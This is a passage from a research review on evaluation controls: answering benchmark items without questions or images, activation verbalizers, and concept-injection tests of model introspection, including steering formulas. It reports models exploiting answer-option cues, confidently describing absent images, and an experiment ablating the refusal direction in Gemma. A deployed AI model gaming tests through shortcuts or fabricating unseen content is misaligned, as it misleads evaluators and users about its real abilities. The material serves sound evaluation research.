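*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) used a similar baseline for questions about images. It compared the log-probability of the correct answer given the question text, without the image, with its log-probability given only "What is the answer?". The difference shows how much the text alone gives away. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the difference averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions with images. If the logarithms are natural, the text made the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, the average was −0.41, so the text made the correct answer less likely.

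In *Understanding Prior Bias and Choice Paralysis in Transformer-based Language Representation Models*, Shen and Kejriwal (2022) tested the RoBERTa language model by either removing the question or replacing it with one unrelated to the options. A model without a prior bias should fall to chance in both cases. An unrelated question has the advantage of keeping the prompt similar to a normal test item.

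For images, the choice of replacement can reverse the conclusion. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested models with blank images, wrong images from the same domain and wrong images from another domain. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as if the image supported the question in 74% of cases with a blank, 38% with a wrong image from the same domain and 24% with one from another domain. Fine-tuning a copy on normal examples plus blanks that it should decline reduced the rate on blanks to zero, but the rate on both kinds of wrong image was 92%. A test that used only blanks would have missed this failure. Wrong images are harder to score, however. Two human annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 responses to same-domain images, compared with 13 of 140 for blanks.

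Refusals are another problem, because models may refuse unusual inputs such as blanks and missing questions. Suppose the new prompt in the worked example also made the model refuse half of the options-only items. If refusals count as wrong, the options-only score drops from 43% to 21.5% and the input-dependent gain rises from 2 points to 23.5, so the same shortcut would look like a skill that depends entirely on the question. Crediting each refusal with a 25% guess gives a gain of 11 points, which is still far too high. It is safer to report refusals separately and to get an answer to every item, either by requiring a choice or by comparing the probabilities of the four letters.

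The wording of the prompt affects these scores too. When Asadi and colleagues left out an image without comment, GPT-5.1 scored higher than when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher without being told in 23 of 30 subjects and lower in five. A control that tells the model an input is missing can therefore underestimate how much of the score the model can get without that input.

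### Text: answering from the options alone

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models the options from three multiple-choice tests without the questions. In 11 of 12 cases, the models beat the baseline of always choosing the most common letter. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, Llama 2 70B scored 58.5%, 33 points above that baseline.

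The researchers then tried to find out why. Prompts that the models could answer only if they had memorised the test beat the baseline just once, and barely, so memorisation was not the main cause. The researchers also showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct, to separate a default prior, such as a general tendency to favour certain phrases, from a comparison between the options. On two of the tests, the models did worse with single options than with all four together, so a prior over individual options could not explain the whole score. On HellaSwag, two models did better with single options, which is consistent with a default prior.

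Fine-tuning can find many more of these cues than prompting can. When Chandak and colleagues applied their options-only fine-tuning to MMMU-Pro, where they put chance at 10%, the model scored 51% on new items without seeing the image or the question. It scored 93% on GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag that its makers selected to reduce this problem. These figures show how much information the options contain, not how much of it another model uses. They matter most when the intervention is fine-tuning on similar questions, because the model can then learn the cues.

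Options written by language models seem to make the problem worse. The fine-tuned model scored 39% on the original MMLU, whose questions come from human exams, and 61% on a version in which a language model wrote the questions and all the options.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tests a common elicitation method, asking a model to reason before it answers, with and without the question. Across 36 combinations of model and test, reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 when the question was present and in 15 when it was absent. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, three models scored about as well from the options alone as from the full item when they answered immediately, but clearly better from the full item when they reasoned first. Reasoning therefore did more than improve guessing, which the ordinary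 score alone could not have shown.

Some of the score that remains when the question is removed may reflect skill. BenchMarker, a tool for auditing tests, illustrates this with an item whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could pick the soda can because it is the only drink. It could also infer that the question is about recycling, since the other three are hard to recycle, and pick the can because it is recyclable. Subtracting the options-only score removes both kinds of success, although the second requires much of the knowledge the test is meant to measure.

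Balepur, Desai and Rudinger looked for this in the models' written reasoning. When a model guessed the missing question and then chose the correct answer, its guess matched the meaning of the original question 83% of the time on one test and 77% on another. When it chose a wrong answer, the figures were 9% and 13%. This is good evidence that some options-only success involves real knowledge. It isn't conclusive, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and a model may remember a question that it appears to infer.

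*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) turns the distinction into a rule. Three models answer each item from its options alone and guess the missing question. The tool reports a shortcut only if the models answer correctly and the guessed question doesn't match the real one. The best automated judge of these matches agreed with human labels 82% of the time. In one of the 12 audited benchmarks, 21% of items had shortcuts by this definition. Researchers have used a simpler filter on WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biology knowledge, dropping questions that models can answer from the options alone.

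The opposite test keeps the question and removes the answer options. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that this cut the accuracy of 12 models on medical questions by an average of 31.3 points (range roughly 24 to 40). The lead of larger models over smaller ones from the same developer grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points, so the options had helped the smaller models more. Not all of the drop in accuracy comes from shortcuts, since options also allow lucky guesses and legitimate elimination. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), which compared formats across 27 models and 15 benchmarks, found that large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to score well above their free-text results because they exploited information in the options. Evaluators who use reasoning to elicit capability should therefore check that the gain also appears in free-text answers.

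### Images: answering without looking

Asadi and colleagues measured how much of its accuracy on a visual test a model keeps without the images, dividing its accuracy without them by its accuracy with them. For four leading models of 2025, this ratio averaged 70–80% over six benchmarks and ranged from 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks.

This ratio gives a model credit for guessing. On a yes/no test, a model with no skill at all would score 50% with and without images, for a ratio of 100%. Ye and colleagues subtract the chance score c from both figures:

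ρ = (A without image − c) / (A with image − c)

The correction can make a large difference. The untrained 3B model had nearly identical raw ratios on two visual tests, 0.83 on BLINK and 0.85 on MathVerse. The corrected ratios were 0.27 and 0.66, so the model needed the images far more on BLINK.

Correcting for guessing also changes the results for the frontier models. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions correctly without images, or 48%, and scored 76% with them, a raw ratio of 0.63. The corrected ratio is 0.45 if each question has four options, as Asadi and colleagues describe, or 0.57 if each has ten, as Chandak and colleagues count. Asadi and colleagues emphasise that every model's score without images was larger than the gain from adding them. With four options, this is no longer true for GPT-5.1 after the correction, because it scored 23 points above chance without images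 and gained 28 with them. The main finding holds in either case, because a model scoring even 23 points above chance on a visual test without any images shows a serious flaw in the test.

A model reveals its default prior when it invents the contents of a missing image. Asadi and colleagues call these inventions mirages. The models they tested confidently described absent images more than 60% of the time on average, and most did so at least 90% of the time under instructions that are common in evaluations. They also asked Gemini 3 Pro to give a diagnosis from several kinds of missing medical image, 200 times for each kind. It named diseases much more often than it reported a normal result, and its common answers included heart attacks and melanoma. On a test made up mostly of sick patients, any intervention that strengthened this tendency would raise the score.

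To clean up three benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which removed 74–77% of the items from each. But on a five-option test, three models guessing independently would remove 49% of the questions. The filter also keeps questions on which the text points to a wrong answer. On MicroVQA, a five-option microscopy test, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after the cleaning, below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures. To measure a gain, it is better to keep all the questions and compare the four cells.

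Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way vision-language models learn. They prove that, in ordinary training, the best model that ignores the image has a loss only I(A;V|Q) higher than the best model that uses it, where A is the answer, V the image and Q the question. I(A;V|Q) is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the question already gives most of the answer away, training puts very little pressure on the model to use the image. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns how to handle them.

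A model that answers correctly without an image may still use the image when it has one. Ben-Levi and colleagues tested whether the activations of two open models show when this happens. They labelled an answer given with the image as a mirage if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, without it. On sets where paraphrases of the same question had produced both kinds of answer, probes of the activations identified mirages with 72% accuracy for one model and 61% for the other. A classifier that read only the words of the answers got 65% and 52%, so the activations contain a little extra information.

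The labels are also doubtful, because a model may look at an image, find that it confirms the likely answer and give the same answer it would have given without it. Probes that used the difference between the activations with and without the image did much better, at 92% and 77%, but part of that success arises because the labels came from comparing the same two runs. The researchers hypothesize that models sometimes answer from the text and sometimes form a false internal image, and say this still needs to be tested with experiments that alter the activations.

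Training can also teach a model to say that an image is missing or wrong. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models on correct images, along with blanks and two kinds of wrong image that the models were meant to decline. Before training, the models answered as if the image were valid in 45–88% of the invalid cases. Afterwards they did so in 3–18%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B the rate fell to 0.4% for blanks but only to 24% for wrong images from the same domain. That model also declined 15% of valid images after training, up from 3%. When they instead taught it to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images, it answered as if the image were valid in 77% of all invalid cases, up from 45%, so refusal training alone does not explain the improvement.

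Declining to answer when the image is blank is useful in a hospital, but it complicates the control. A model that always does this scores zero without the input, even if it uses shortcuts when an image is present. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that its ordinary answers depend on what the image shows.

### Activations: describing a model without seeing inside it

The input can also be a set of activations. A verbalizer is a language model that receives the activations of another model, the target, and describes in words what they contain. Researchers use verbalizers to look for knowledge that the target doesn't reveal in its answers. But a verbalizer has its own knowledge of the world, and a correct description may come entirely from that knowledge.

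*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two such methods on questions like the currency of a country named in the target model's input text. Patchscopes inserts activations into a model that has had no special training, while LIT first trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbalizer, LIT averaged 64% over six kinds of fact and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also scored 64% when given the input text instead of activations. With Ministral 8B, LIT scored 61%, Patchscopes 27%, and the model given the text instead of activations 68%.

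These tests could not show that a verbalizer reads anything beyond the text. The researchers therefore fine-tuned only the target on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and games, so that the verbalizer could not answer from its own training. Neither method recovered a single attribute. When they instead trained only the verbalizer on similar facts, Patchscopes averaged 37% and LIT 27%. When they trained both models on the facts, the averages were almost the same, at 35% and 24%.

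Li and colleagues used small models and only two methods, so newer verbalizers may do better. The information may also have been hard to extract by any method, since a probe trained on the target's activations scored only 18–38% on attributes with at most ten possible values. But if a verbalizer gives the same answers whether or not the target has the information, those answers are not evidence that the target has it. Experiments in which models must name a concept injected into their activations include trials with no injection, to check whether the models name the concept anyway.

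### Does a model ignore the input when it has it?

A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it is given. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with a contrast set of 820 questions. They searched six common-sense tests for pairs of questions that could share the same two options but had different correct answers. For example, the options might be "the sun" and "the rain", with the first correct for one question and the second correct for the other. A model that uses only the options can do no better than chance on such pairs.

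Twelve models kept nearly the same ranking on the contrast set as on the original tests, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 under two prompt formats. No model owed its high position mainly to cues in the options. This is a strong argument against treating an options-only score as the fake share of the full score. But the ranking would also stay the same if all the models relied on the options to a similar degree. The result also only compares models with each other, so a gain from an intervention could still come from the options.

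Balepur and Rudinger warn that subtracting the options-only score does not reveal how a model would do without shortcuts. The model could also have used knowledge to answer some of the questions it can answer from the options alone. As its guessing improves, there are fewer questions on which knowledge can visibly change the result.

One rough adjustment looks only at the questions that the model gets wrong without the input, and calculates the share that it gets right when the input returns:

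s = (A with input − A without input) / (1 − A without input)

This assumes that the model keeps all the correct answers it could give without the input. In the worked example, s rises from 15/70, or 21%, to 17/57, or 30%. The improvement is about 8 points rather than 2, though it applies to a smaller set of questions that may differ in difficulty. Both figures are well below the 15-point gain in the ordinary scores.

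Subtraction can be badly wrong when accuracy is near the ceiling. Suppose an intervention raises accuracy from 90% to 95% with the input and from 40% to 70% without it. The input is just as useful as before on the questions that need it, since s is 83% both before and after. Yet the input-dependent gain is −25 points, which looks like a severe loss of skill, because the score with the input had almost no room to rise. Harder questions would be a better solution than the adjustment, which becomes very noisy when few questions remain.

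Contrast pairs avoid much of this difficulty because they fix a model's score without the input at a known level. An evaluator can run them before and after the intervention. If the score rises, the model must be using the question in some way, though it might only be matching words in the question to words in an option.

Ye and colleagues built pairs of this kind from images. In one pair, the model must give the x-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot, which is at (−1, −1) in the first image and (6, −1) in the second. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so a model that gives the same answer regardless of the image scores zero.

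They then trained a 7B model on scenes in which it had to find a point from such a description. On new scenes with more points than any in training, its accuracy on individual questions rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Accuracy was zero when the test images were grey. Unlike in the geometry experiment, training on grey images produced essentially no gain, so here the model had learned from the images.

Paired questions also revealed a loss that the ordinary benchmark did not show. In two long training runs on the geometry problems, with real diagrams throughout, benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but the models got worse at finding a named point and reading its coordinates. The share of image pairs they answered correctly on this task fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

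## Do models report injected concepts, or do they just say yes?

Concept injection tests whether a language model can notice a change to its own activations. A researcher asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The researcher adds a steering vector for a concept, such as bread, while the model reads the question and writes its answer. Trials without a vector are the input-removal control.

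Several interventions make models report injections far more often, and the researchers who found them interpret the gains as elicitation. But a steering vector might directly strengthen a bias towards "yes". Naming the concept is also ambiguous evidence, because a model with a "bread" vector in its activations tends to write about bread whether or not it has noticed anything. Detecting an injection and identifying the concept therefore need separate controls.

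### The original experiment

Lindsey (2026) introduced the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 random words and told the model in the test prompt that half of the trials would contain an injected thought.

At the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. An answer counted only if it claimed detection before mentioning the concept, so the model could not have inferred the injection from its own writing. The released Claude models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. Random vectors worked less well, as the model reported none until they were as large as a concept vector at four times the usual strength, and then it reported only 9 out of 100.

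### Three ways to raise detection

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, changed the prompt. They injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed an opening exchange, then stopped the injection before asking about it, so the model could rely only on what it had stored while reading that exchange. With a short description of the experiment, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model's earlier internal states can affect its later ones and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

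In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) suspected that safety training teaches models to deny having thoughts, so they removed the refusal direction from Gemma-3-27B's activations. This direction is the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Detection of injected concepts rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%.

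They also trained a bias vector, which is a steering vector that stays on all the time. The training set had 8,000 labelled examples about 400 concepts, half of them with an injection. On 100 other concepts, detection rose by 74.7 points, with no false positives before or after training.

| Intervention | Detection | False positives | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative document | 0.3% → 39.9% | 0.2% → 0.8% | 0.13 → 2.15 |
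| Refusal direction removed | 10.8% → 63.8% | 0% → 7.3% | 1.34 → 1.78 with 100 control trials; 2.05 → 1.80 with 1,000 |
| Trained bias vector | Up 74.7 points | 0% → 0% | Up by at least 2.29 |

The d′ values use the formula for yes/no tests, with the log-linear correction where the model made no false reports.

### Could the criterion alone have moved?

A lower criterion for answering "yes" cannot explain the effect of the informative document. If d′ had stayed at 0.13, a detection rate of 39.9% would have come with a false positive rate of about 35%, far above the 0.8% that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured. However, their percentages are average probabilities of "yes", not counts of answers, and each prompt has only one control text. The 0.8% is therefore precise for one wording but weak evidence about others. When a poetic text replaced the informative document, the probability of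 "yes" was 47% even without an injection, and injecting a concept lowered it.

The document doesn't help every model. It raised Qwen2.5-72B's balanced accuracy from 55% to 88.6%, but Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing.

For the refusal direction, whether the corrected d′ rose or fell depends on the number of control trials. Macar and colleagues list 100 injection trials per concept but don't give the number of control trials for this comparison. If the original 0% came from 100 control trials, the corrected d′ started at 1.34 and rose. If it came from 1,000, d′ started at 2.05 and fell.

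The result would be a pure criterion shift if the original false positive rate was about 0.12%, or one in 860. At that rate, 100 control trials would produce no false positives 89% of the time, and even 1,000 trials would produce none 31% of the time. More control trials without a false positive would weaken the case for better discrimination, because they would show that the original d′ was already high. After about 2,600 such trials, an evaluator could be 95% confident that removing the refusal direction had not raised d′.

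This calculation assumes that the evidence varies equally on trials with and without an injection, which is doubtful here. At a higher injection strength, Gemma detected 55 of 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. If the evidence varies more on injection trials, a pure criterion shift would require an even lower original false positive rate. If the spread without an injection were 0.6 times the spread with one, that rate would be about 0.002%, and any higher rate would mean a real gain in sensitivity.

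Even a pure criterion shift would mean that the unmodified Gemma already had a d′ of about 1.8, and that a very strict criterion hid most of it. That would fit Macar and colleagues' claim that ordinary prompting underelicits the skill. The share of detections in which Gemma also named the right concept fell from 43% to 38%, so the extra reports were almost as likely to do so as the original ones.

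The refusal result also appeared in four other models, though less strongly. Each model's largest gain in detection rate minus false positive rate ranged from 14.6 points in OLMo-3.1-32B to 58.2 in Gemma, and removing a random direction of the same size mostly had no effect or lowered the score. But these comparisons used only ten control trials per setting, so a model with a true false positive rate of 7.3% would show no false positives 47% of the time.

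The bias vector's effect is harder to explain as a criterion shift. A 74.7-point rise in the hit rate raises z(H) by at least 2.29 from any starting rate, and a pure criterion shift would raise z(F) by the same amount. If the final test had ten control trials per concept, as the training set did, then 1,000 trials without a false positive would put the final false positive rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Under a pure criterion shift, the original rate would then have been below one in four million. An experiment of this size couldn't rule that out, but that criterion would be remarkably strict for a model that makes false reports when the wording changes.

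Gemma can report an injected concept when there is none. Each trial in the experiment had a number from 1 to 10, but when Macar and colleagues asked about "Trial 30", Gemma reliably reported apples. Many control trials on ten nearly identical prompts give a good estimate of the false positive rate for those prompts, but a rate of zero may not hold for another prompt.

### Did the bias vector elicit the skill or teach it?

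Macar and colleagues argue that the bias vector elicited an existing ability, mostly by amplifying components the model already had. A higher d′ alone can't establish this, because the vector was trained on 8,000 examples with correct answers and could have taught the model the task. Their evidence is that the vector worked on concepts outside the training set and improved detection of injections at layers after the one where they had placed it. The layers at which injections worked best also stayed much the same.

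The form of the intervention also supports them. The vector adds the same numbers to the activations whether or not a concept is injected, so the rest of the model, which training left unchanged, must distinguish the two cases. Removing the refusal direction also greatly increased detection, without using any examples of the task.

On the other hand, a fixed vector can make a network combine its existing parts in a new way. With the vector on, the feature that normally contributed most to the answer "no" became weaker, and much of the computation shifted to features in the last few layers. The vector also contains a direction that promotes the word "yes". That direction is not the whole explanation, because a simple push towards "yes" would have caused false positives, but these findings do suggest that the vector works partly by weakening a default "no".

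The bias vector's side effects show that the gain was narrow and that the vector did not bring out a general ability to self-report. Macar and colleagues tested whether Gemma could tell its own answers from text they had inserted as if Gemma had written it. The vector cut detection of inserted text from 36.3% to 16.1% and false alarms from 5.6% to 3.1%. As a result, d′ fell from 1.24 to 0.88, and Gemma became more inclined to claim every answer as its own. It also became less likely to mention hints that had changed its answers, and its responses to those questions were about half as long.

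Training the same kind of vector on the base model would be a useful check. The base version of Gemma reports an injection in 42.3% of control trials and about as often when a concept has been injected, so it shows no sign of being able to detect injections. If training on 8,000 examples also made the base model good at detection, it would seem much more likely that the training had taught the finished model the skill.

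Detection can also appear without any training on the task. A version of OLMo-3.1-32B that had only learned to imitate example answers reported injections 11.5 percentage points less often when there was one than when there wasn't. After Macar and colleagues trained it on 5,000 ordinary pairs of better and worse answers, it reported injections 14.4 points more often when there was one. When they shuffled which answer was labeled better, the difference was only 0.6 points. They don't know why preference training has this effect.

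### Does an injection push a model towards "yes"?

Injecting a concept could itself make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. To test for this, researchers need to inject a concept and ask a question whose correct answer is "no", because control trials without an injection cannot detect the bias. Lindsey ran this test on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions.

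Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, got a very different result with Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the question about injected thoughts with unrelated questions, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese, across 40 combinations of injection layer and strength. For each combination, they measured how much the injection raised the model's internal score for "yes" relative to "no". The increases were almost identical for both kinds of question, with a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of −0.006. This model's yes/no answers therefore gave no evidence that it detected the injections. A researcher who compared only trials with and without an injection could have mistaken the bias toward "yes" for an ability to detect them.

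The results for larger models are less clear-cut. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen3-235B several absurd questions in a format close to the original. With a concept injected at one layer and strength, the model answered that it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. At many other layers, it reported an injection in another model as often as in itself.

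d′ depends heavily on the choice of control. At this layer, Qwen reported injections in 53.9% of coherent trials, averaged over strengths, and made no false reports in 30 trials without an injection. This gives a d′ of about 2.2 after correction. If we instead count the "hands" answers under injection as false positives, and assume that detection at that strength was close to the average, d′ falls to about 0.65. Some of the apparent detection is therefore a tendency to agree with strange claims in this setting. A smaller effect remains, because the rate of "yes" answers to absurd questions never reached the detection rate at the layers with a clear first-person advantage.

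Shifts measured in percentage points can also hide a yes-bias. With the informative document in the prompt, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%, which multiplies the odds by about 82. The same multiplication would raise a probability of 0.001% to only 0.08%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that obvious factual questions shifted by less than 0.2 points, but their starting probabilities were so close to zero that even a strong yes-bias would barely have moved them. On questions that confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the shift was as large as 25.8 points. In several conditions it was larger than the shift on the question about injections.

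A better test is to compare the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no", as Hahami and colleagues did, because these can change even when the probability of "yes" is close to zero. Lederman and Mahowald made a similar comparison in two very large models. On ordinary questions whose correct answer is "no", an injection lowered the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers. On the question about injections, it raised the ratio, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000, even in trials where the model then denied noticing anything. A general bias toward "yes" cannot explain both results, because it would raise the ratio on both kinds of question.

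Macar and colleagues looked for the cause inside Gemma by splitting the activity of its layers into features, which are patterns that each respond to something recognisable. Some features promote the answer "no" and are most active when there is no injection. When the researchers reset the 200 strongest of these to their no-injection values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Doing the same to the 200 features that most promoted "yes" made no meaningful difference. So an injection leads Gemma to report detection mainly by switching off a default "no".

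A single direction for "yes" also does not explain which vectors Gemma detects. If it did, then for any two concepts A and B, at most one of the vectors A minus B and B minus A would trigger a report when injected. Both triggered reports for 23.3% of the pairs drawn from easily detected concepts.

### An injection, or just something odd?

A model can pass all of these controls by noticing that something is unusual, without recognising that anyone has changed its activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this by adding trials with no injection. Instead, they put a passage before the usual instructions telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and must bring it up in every response.

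When the only options were "injection" and "no injection", Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 10.9% of trials with a real injection and in 48.5% of trials with the manipulated text. It made no false reports in ordinary control trials, so a standard test would have shown few hits but perfect specificity. One could object that "injection" was the better of two wrong answers after such a strange passage. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with "prompt manipulation" as a third option. In one version, Llama-3.1-70B labelled 40.2% of real injections as injections and 37.6% as prompt manipulation.

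The best injection setting found for Gemma in the two-option test was at layer 8, while Macar and colleagues got their highest rates at layer 37. A wider search might have produced a better separation. Still, the experiment shows that a model can succeed on the original test without recognising injections as injections.

This problem differs from response bias because a model that detects anomalies does use its activations, and its d′ on the original test is correctly above zero. But it would be a mistake to expect the same skill on a test that requires the model to identify where the anomaly came from.

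### Tests that a yes-bias cannot pass

Hahami and colleagues replaced the yes/no question with two comparisons. In sentence localization, the model reads several numbered sentences, and the researchers inject a concept into the activations for one of them. The model must give that sentence's number. They inject the concept into each sentence in turn, so a preference for one number gives no advantage. In strength comparison, they inject a concept into two sentences at different strengths and ask which injection was stronger. They then swap the strengths and ask again, so a model that always answers "1" scores exactly 50%.

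An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the same size as the one whose yes/no answers had been worthless, picked the right sentence out of five about 88% of the time at the best layer and strength, compared with 20% for guessing. The 3-billion-parameter model scored about 65%, and the 1-billion-parameter model did no better than chance. The yes/no test could therefore make a small model's bias look like detection, or hide a real sensitivity behind that bias.

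These scores are for the best settings. Over all the layers and strengths in a test with ten sentences, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged only 16.8%, against 10% for guessing. The localization test removes yes-bias but does not rule out every shortcut. A strong vector may make one sentence stand out so much that the model copies its number without registering an injected thought.

Hahami and colleagues then trained the models on sentence localization. The smallest model's average rose from 9.6% to 60.6%. Before training, even its best setting had reached only 15.4%, so this looks more like teaching than elicitation, although the paper also describes training as unlocking a latent capacity. The two larger models had already scored 100% at their best settings, so training extended that ability to more layers and strengths.

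The paper also reports that the gain carried over to strength comparison, where the smallest model's average rose from 30.2% to 52.2% without any training on that task. Chance is 50%, so the untrained model tended to choose the weaker injection, and training only raised the average to about the level of guessing. The best single setting rose from 49.9% to 100%, which is better evidence of transfer, though the researchers picked it from many.

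### Naming the concept

A model that detects an injection may still be unable to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald argue that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that a model notices something unusual and then guesses what it is. Qwen's wrong guesses support this, since 74.8% of them were "apple". "Apple" was also the most common wrong guess from Llama 3.1 405B, at 21.3%. Lindsey found that it was among the most common false reports from a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals, in trials without an injection. When asked to name a word, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%, so its wrong guesses seem to come from a default prior over words. With the injection prompt alone, the probability of "apple" stayed below 0.02%, so the prompt does not bring out this prior without an injection.

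Correct guesses could have an equally simple cause, since steering with a concept makes a model more likely to mention it. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering before the model began its answer, correct identification fell sharply. In another experiment, they wrote the concept word into the model's earlier reply. This affected the two abilities differently, raising identification by up to 17.7 points and detection by up to 11.4, with no false positives.

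The features that Macar and colleagues found in Gemma suggest the same conclusion. When the researchers reset the features that promote a "no" answer, detection fell by almost three-quarters. But when they began the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, resetting those features reduced correct naming of the concept only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried to separate a model's ability to identify an injected concept from its tendency to mention a concept it is being steered toward. They removed the vector, showed the model a shuffled list of nine concepts and asked for the number of the injected one. The informative document raised the mutual information between the injected concept and the model's choice from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, out of a possible 3.17. In the best of their 24 prompt conditions, it reached 1.66 bits. In that condition, the model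 correctly picked "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". These figures come from a layer just before the end of the network, where the information was strongest.

Since a fixed preference gives zero bits, the model's activations must contain information about the particular concept. The result doesn't show that the model recognised the concept as injected, because a trace of "death" left over from the earlier text could make the model more likely to pick that item from the list. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also found the most information about the concept in conditions where detection was at chance.

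The strongest evidence for identification comes from a test of vision-language models. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) showed six models a plain grey image and injected one of 150 concepts while each model wrote its answer. The model had to say what it saw, whether there was an injected thought and what the thought was.

Gemma-3-27B reported 44.7% of the injections. In 34.7% of trials, it also named the concept without claiming to see it in the image. It made three false reports in 972 trials without an injection. These rates give a detection d′ of about 2.6, with a range of 2.2 to 3.1 from uncertainty in the false positive rate alone. With only 30 control trials, the range would have been far wider. Random vectors of the same relative strength never triggered a report, and injections never changed a correct "no" to "yes" on 100 factual questions.

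To measure the ordinary effect of steering, the researchers injected the same concepts but asked only for the main object in the image and the first word that came to mind. Gemma gave the exact concept word in 3.3% of these trials, compared with 31.3% when they asked about injected thoughts. Steering alone therefore does not seem to explain most of its correct answers. The comparison is imperfect because asking for the first word that comes to mind may elicit words the model usually gives, making the injected concept less likely to appear.

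The other models did not share this ability. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61.3% of injections and never reported one when there was none, so it detected them better than Gemma did. But it gave the exact word in only 3.3% of trials, compared with 8.7% under steering alone. InternVL3.5-8B reported an injected thought for all 150 ordinary pictures of the concepts, even though nothing had been injected, and often gave an association, such as "ripe" for an apple.

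Even Gemma's result depends on the conditions. When the image showed an unrelated object, detection fell from 44.7% to 15.3% and correct naming from 34.7% to 2.7%. Stronger injections made the model more likely to report the concept as something it could see. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues paraphrased the instructions, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of the pictures of concepts, although nothing had been injected.

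## Can changing a prior unlock a skill?

Changing a prior can unlock a skill if the old prior overrode or prevented a computation that the model could already carry out. Gemma's default "no", which suppresses reports of injected concepts, looks like one such case. So an evaluator who shows that an intervention changed a prior hasn't yet ruled out that the gain reflects a real skill.

### Steering as a shift in prior odds

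Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe steering and example-filled prompts with a single formula. They treat the model as choosing between a concept c, such as a psychopathic persona, and everything else, c′. By Bayes' rule, the odds on c after reading a prompt x are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better c explains the prompt than c′ does. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

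log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

In this account, steering changes the first term on the right and examples in the prompt change the second. The version that the researchers fitted to data is

log o = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here o is the odds on the concept, m the steering strength, a the effect of one unit of steering, b the log prior odds without steering, N the number of examples, and γ the weight of their evidence. The exponent makes each additional example count less than the last.

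The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−log o)), converts log odds into a probability. It is S-shaped, so the formula predicts curves that are flat near 0% and 100% and steep in the middle. Because the terms add, steering should shift the learning curve sideways without changing its shape.

Suppose b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, so the evidence grows with the square root of N. The table compares no steering with steering that adds 2 to the log odds.

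| Examples in the prompt | Without steering | With steering | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 1.6 points |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 38 points |
| 36 | 50% | 88% | 38 points |
| 64 | 88% | 98% | 10 points |

The same vector looks like it has almost no effect with no examples and a very large effect with 16. The number of examples needed to reach 50%, N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)), falls from 36 to 16.

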